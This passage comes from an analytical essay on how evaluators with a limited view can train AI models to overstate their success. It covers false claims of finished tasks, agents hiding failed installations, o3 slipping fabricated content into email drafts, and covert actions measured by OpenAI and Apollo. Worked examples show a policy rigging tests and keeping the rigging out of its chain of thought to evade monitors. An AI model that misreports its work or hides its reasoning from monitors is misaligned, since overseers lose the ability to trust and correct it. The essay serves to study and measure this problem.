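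The score is also too low for missing evidence alone to explain it, since a judge with no evidence would get about 50% by guessing. Reversing all of this model's verdicts would have made about 64% of them correct, so in this sample the transcripts did contain some information, which the model misinterpreted. It may have mistaken suspicious-looking but harmless steps for cheating. It may also have applied a different definition of cheating than the annotators did, since people disagree about whether a failed or abandoned exploit counts.

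An average approval rate can be reassuring even when the individual verdicts are poor. In the same figures, if an honest run is worth 1 and a cheating run 0, average overestimation is 26/80, or 32.5%, and average underestimation is 25/80, or 31.25%. Because these errors nearly cancel, the model accepted 51.25% of the runs as honest, close to the true share of 50%, although it misjudged most of them.

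Zheng and colleagues contrast this result with the 96% accuracy of their full system, which uses the host's records. But they measured that accuracy on a different set of 144 runs and excluded the 18 on which the system declined to give a verdict. Counting those as failures, the system was right in 121 of 144 cases, or 84%. It also used an analysis of each task's files and a team of six specialised AI auditors. A fair test of the records would give the same model the same 80 transcripts with the records added. Without that test, the gap between 36% and 96% can't show how much the missing evidence lowers accuracy.

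### Screenshots and later evidence

Agents that operate ordinary software through its screen raise a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the true state of such a task as including the computer's files, databases, memory and network connections, and a screenshot shows only part of this. When the developer can't inspect the state directly, the reward has to be based on what is visible. A page may show a confirmation message even though the database rejected the change, and a judge who sees only the page will reward the failed change as much as a successful one.

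For many of these tasks, a program can check the database afterwards, and researchers can measure a screenshot judge's errors against the result. Hu and colleagues consider such checks easier to audit than human preferences, but they don't assume the checks are complete or impossible to game.

Waiting before asking for a judgement can also reveal more, but only if the events that looked alike have different consequences. In one installation example, the evaluator waits until the user has tried to run a program that needs NumPy. The program works after a silent installation and fails after a skipped one, so the evaluator can tell them apart. It then values every option correctly, and training selects the default installation. When the evaluator saw only the log, training never selected that option at any level of trust.

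Waiting doesn't help with CUDA, because CUDA is missing both after a hidden failure and when the agent stopped after installing the driver. A user who tries to run a CUDA program will see the same error in either case, so the evaluator's estimate doesn't change and the agent still hides its failures. A record of the agent's commands would immediately distinguish the two cases. Developers who can make only one improvement should first find two events that the evaluator confuses and check which kind of evidence distinguishes them.

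### What the studies measure

The table sets out how far each study measures deceptive inflation.

| Study | Judge | What the judge lacked | Did the policy train on this judge? | Deceptive inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and ghost, cited by Lang and Forré | Program | Which goal the policy reached | Yes | Consistent with it |
| Questions, Wen and colleagues | Reward model | The story | Yes | Consistent with it, but scores and accuracy share no scale |
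| Questions, Wen and colleagues | People | Time and sometimes skill | No, on the reward model | Measured against the starting model |
| Programs, Wen and colleagues | People | Time and sometimes skill | No, on the two easiest tests | Measured against the starting model |
| Full stories, Chandna and colleagues | Reward model | Nothing it needed | Yes | No sign of it, as accuracy and reward both rose |
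| Transcripts, Zheng and colleagues | Language model | The host's records | No training | Measures only the judge's errors |

The clearest measurements therefore come from judges who were short of time. The judge that lacked evidence was a reward model, and its scores can't be compared directly with the truth because they are in different units. Asking the reward model for the probability that the answer is correct would solve this, because the experimenter could compare that probability with the answer key.

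None of these studies establishes overjustification in a language model, though Wen and colleagues' results contain two hints of it. With the general reward model, underestimation fell by 1 point, assuming correctness stayed the same. Chandna and colleagues put the original model's accuracy at about 52% before training and 50% after. With those figures, underestimation and the true return both fell by 2 points, which meets the definition of overjustification. But 2 points is five questions out of 250, and the accuracies are approximate.

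The other hint comes from the models trained on the true reward. Their answers were right more often, but their explanations were unconvincing, and many judges chose "unsure", which counts as a rejection. Compared with training on the true reward, training on a reward model may have traded some correctness for persuasiveness. Checking this would require the share of right answers that people rejected, but Wen and colleagues report only how often people approved wrong ones.

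An experiment on overjustification would have to let the policy give up some true reward to provide evidence. For example, a computer-use agent could choose which screenshot the judge sees. Suppose the agent has to change a customer's address. The change works 70% of the time and earns a true reward of 1 when it does. The page reads "Saved" either way. The agent can open the settings page to see whether the change worked, but the time this takes subtracts 0.1 from the true reward, and the agent can't retry a failed change. A judge who sees only "Saved" correctly estimates a 70% chance of success.

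| Policy | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit "Saved" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Open the settings page and always submit it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the settings page but submit it only after a success | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0 |

Training selects the last policy. This policy has 0.21 less underestimation than the best policy and a true return that is 0.1 lower, so this is overjustification. Overestimation is the same for both policies, so this isn't deceptive inflation, even though the agent chooses its evidence selectively.

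A stricter judge, who treats anything except a good settings page as a failure, would value the first policy at 0 and the other two at 0.6. This judge would no longer overrate the agent's failures, but the agent would still waste 0.1 on every task. With a judge who reads the database, the first policy would score 0.7 and the agent would have no reason to open the settings page. An experimenter could train the same agent once with each judge and count the extra steps it takes to produce proof, after checking that those steps don't make the task more likely to succeed.

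## What reports on deployed systems can show

Experiments have shown that training a model with an evaluator that sees only part of what happened can make the model misleading. It is harder to tell whether this has happened in deployed products, because users see how a system behaves, but usually only its developer knows which reward produced the behaviour.

### Where the view is limited

ChatGPT users rate answers without seeing the web pages behind them, and Lang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train models on such ratings. The users' limited view could have affected the reward, but we can't tell from the policy how much OpenAI used the ratings. Recommendation systems have a similar problem, since people's reactions to the posts they see carry no information about the posts the system left out.

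Automated graders can miss just as much. The scoring program in the billing-records task received only the final file. A grader of a long task might receive only a summary or the last part of a log, because reading everything takes time and money.

More capable systems can make the problem worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, notes that OpenAI's o3 model can do complex work from a single prompt, which one user he quotes compares to delegating. He says this makes the work harder to check, especially for non-experts.

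### Claims of work that nobody did

The problem is older than current models. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, a series of models trained to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, as evidence that o1 sometimes knowingly gave wrong information or left out something important.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the most common failures in deployed systems are simple forms of deception, such as pretending to have completed a task. A developer has little reason to invent such a fault in its own products, so this is good evidence that false claims of success occur. But the paper describes a type of failure rather than a particular case, and doesn't identify the reward that led to it.

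The same post gives figures from controlled tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for hidden misbehaviour. They counted covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The testers designed the situations, so they knew what the models had left out. After the models were trained further to reason about a written rule against scheming before they acted, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that the models may partly have learned to recognise tests, in which case the real improvement would be smaller.

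These rates count all covert actions, including hiding an ability, which makes a model look worse than it is, as well as hiding a failed step, which makes it look better, so they aren't rates of deceptive inflation. The extra training changed what the models learned about honesty rather than what their graders saw, so its success doesn't show whether the graders' limited view caused the original behaviour. OpenAI's system card for o3 says that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but not what information the graders received.

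Users' reports are closer to everyday use but harder to check. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that o3 tried to slip fabricated information into his email drafts. He could see the draft and recognised the fabrication, but nobody outside OpenAI can trace it to a particular reward. Such reports also come only from people who noticed an error, whereas the theory is mainly about errors that evaluators miss.

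### Graders that don't see the reasoning

Some limits on the evaluator's view are deliberate. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes guidelines for reinforcement learning on the company's most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the chain of thought. This is a recommendation, so it doesn't show what graders saw when OpenAI trained its existing models.

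The reason for not grading the chain of thought is to keep it useful to a monitor, which looks for misbehaviour but does not set the reward. If a grader penalises a model for writing "let's hack the test", the model may learn to hack the test without writing that. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and they ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

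Graders that can't see a model's reasoning lose useful evidence. In OpenAI's work on chain-of-thought monitoring, a monitor caught far more reward hacking when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. OpenAI's example is a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code, which is hard to find from the code alone but easy to find if the model writes down what it is doing. The grader can see all the code in this example, so it mainly loses help with reading it. Under the guidelines, developers should also tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, which graders would have to recognise from the actions and results if they couldn't see the reasoning.

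Giving graders the model's reasoning might not help for long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work succeeds half the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does, while rigging the test produces nothing of value but earns 1 if the grader misses it. The grader catches 40% of rigged tests from the actions alone, and 90% if the model also admits the rigging in its reasoning.

| Policy | True return | Reward if graders see only actions | Reward if graders also see reasoning | Hacks a separate monitor catches |
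|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None to catch |
| Rig the test and admit it in the reasoning | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Rig the test without admitting it | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% |

If graders see only actions, rigging the test increases the model's reward, but hiding the rigging from its reasoning adds nothing. If graders also see the reasoning, the model gets the highest reward by rigging the test without mentioning it there. Training might still lead to honest work if the model rarely tries this. Otherwise, the model still rigs the test, and its reasoning becomes less useful to the developer for detecting it.

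The policy determines the content of its reasoning, unlike that of an automatic log. Showing graders more of the commands and files doesn't create this problem, so a developer can withhold the reasoning and still give graders a detailed record of what the agent did.

The monitor helps only if someone acts on what it finds, for example by fixing the tests that agents can rig. If the developer instead reduced the agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged misbehaviour, the monitor would become a grader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

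Developers sometimes fail to keep a model's reasoning hidden from the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such lapses at Anthropic. Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while it was training its Mythos model. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6 also had a smaller, earlier exposure. A developer's stated rule is therefore weak evidence of what its graders had access to.

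Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, question whether a model's reasoning has to be kept out of training altogether. They reward a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels for good and bad behaviour. This improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor. But reasoning can predict a model's output without revealing what happened. For example, a model that writes "I will say the tests passed" in its reasoning accurately predicts its claim, whether or not it ran any tests.

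### Other causes of false success reports

A model can learn to make false claims even when the grader has all the information it needs. Suppose a grader has the answer key to an exam and marks every answer correctly, giving 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so training favours guessing. Subtracting half a point for each wrong answer would lower that average to −0.2 and make "I don't know" the better choice, without giving the grader any new information.

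The model may also be mistaken about what it did, for example because a page showed a change as confirmed when the database had rejected it. Giving the model better information would fix this.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to acknowledge its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or unclear, and to handle failures in its environment better. This training could reduce false claims even if they originally came from the evaluator's limited view, so a drop wouldn't show whether that view was the cause.

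A false report may also come from habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A language model could similarly learn to end its work with "all tests pass" if most rewarded runs ended that way, even if the statement was true every time in training.

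One way to measure reward-seeking is to give models contrasting beliefs. One could adapt this by leading one copy of a model to believe that graders read the full log and another to believe that they read only the final message. If the second copy made more false claims, the model would be responding to what it thought graders could see. If both copies made the same number, the false claims could still come from the graders' limited view, since deceptive inflation doesn't require the model to believe anything about its graders.

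### Long answers and displays of checking

In a deployed assistant, overjustification might appear as a long account of routine steps or a check that the assistant repeats only so that the user can see it. But the user may like long answers, in which case the length adds to the true return, or they may mistake length for quality, which is a misjudgement of something they can see. A repeated check may also catch real mistakes.

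Filan suggested another benefit in his interview with Emmons. Someone who worries that an AI is doing something wrong, or who is designing the next version, may be glad that it gives up some performance to keep them informed. A user who only wants a working program may consider that reporting a waste of time, so whether it is excessive depends on whose interests the true return represents.

A paired comparison could help separate these explanations. People would compare two answers to the same programming task, where the work is equally good but one answer includes a page of test output. They would say which they prefer after seeing only the answers, and again after seeing a complete record of both runs.

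| Share preferring the longer answer, without the record | With the record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | They like the length or misread it as quality |
| 70% | 50% | The output served as evidence and cost them nothing |
| 70% | 30% | The output served as evidence, but they would rather not read it |

Only the last row fits overjustification. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, a 70% preference for the longer answer means it looks better by 0.85, and a 30% preference means it is really worse by 0.85. If people judge the longer answer correctly, they must have underrated the shorter one by 1.7. Training on their first judgements would favour the longer answer and lower the true return by 0.85. Counting the words in deployed answers can't reveal this, because the count would be the same in all three rows.

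### From a false report to the theory

Even an accurate count of false reports isn't enough to establish deceptive inflation. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but claims to have completed 80, and its users believe every claim. If each completed task has a return of 1, the average true return is 0.60, the average observed return is 0.80, and the average overestimation is 0.20. Whether this is deceptive inflation depends on what the best available policy would have done.

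| Best policy | Change in overestimation | Change in observed return | Deceptive inflation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes 70 and claims 70 | +0.20 | +0.10 | Yes |
| Completes 85 and claims 90 | +0.15 | −0.10 | No |
| Completes 65 and claims 85 | 0 | −0.05 | No |

In the second row, the best policy would also have looked better to users, so training failed to find it for some other reason. In the third row, even the best policy makes 20 false claims, perhaps because its tools report success when they have failed. The agent's behaviour is the same in every row, so watching it more closely can't show which row is correct.

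The first row would still not establish what caused the false claims. The users who believed the agent may not have been the ones who supplied its reward. Its graders may have had the full log and given no credit for admitting failure, as in the exam. We can't attribute the false claims to a limited view without knowing what the graders were shown during training.

### The records a developer would have to publish

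Developers hold much of the missing information and could produce the rest. To close the gap, they would have to publish, or let outsiders check:

- what each grader received for each kind of task, including anything the software cut off
- a random sample of training runs that graders accepted and rejected, with their scores and a complete record of what happened on the machine
- how often the model made false claims before, during and after reinforcement learning
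- the same figures for a comparison model, trained from the same starting point by graders who had the complete records

The first item matters because outsiders can easily overlook what a grader is missing, as with the reward model that never saw the story.

The second would make it possible to estimate both overestimation and underestimation. If graders wrongly accepted 40 runs in a random sample of 400, average overestimation would be about 10%, with a margin of roughly 3 points either way. The sample has to include rejected runs, because any underestimation would occur among those. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them later. That would help, provided the stored files also include the machine's records.

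The comparison model would be the most expensive item, but a developer could start with a smaller model or a single type of task. The comparison model would approximate the theory's reference policy. If its graders differed from the deployed model's graders only in what they saw, the comparison would also isolate the effect of that difference.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is to work inside the company for four months with access to selected models, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. It plans to publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect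 its conclusions.

In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the first claim a developer must be able to support is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, which means undermining the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. An agent that says it ran a test when it didn't may not be trying to undermine those mechanisms, so Apollo could correctly find no incentive for subversion in a training run that rewarded false claims of finished work.
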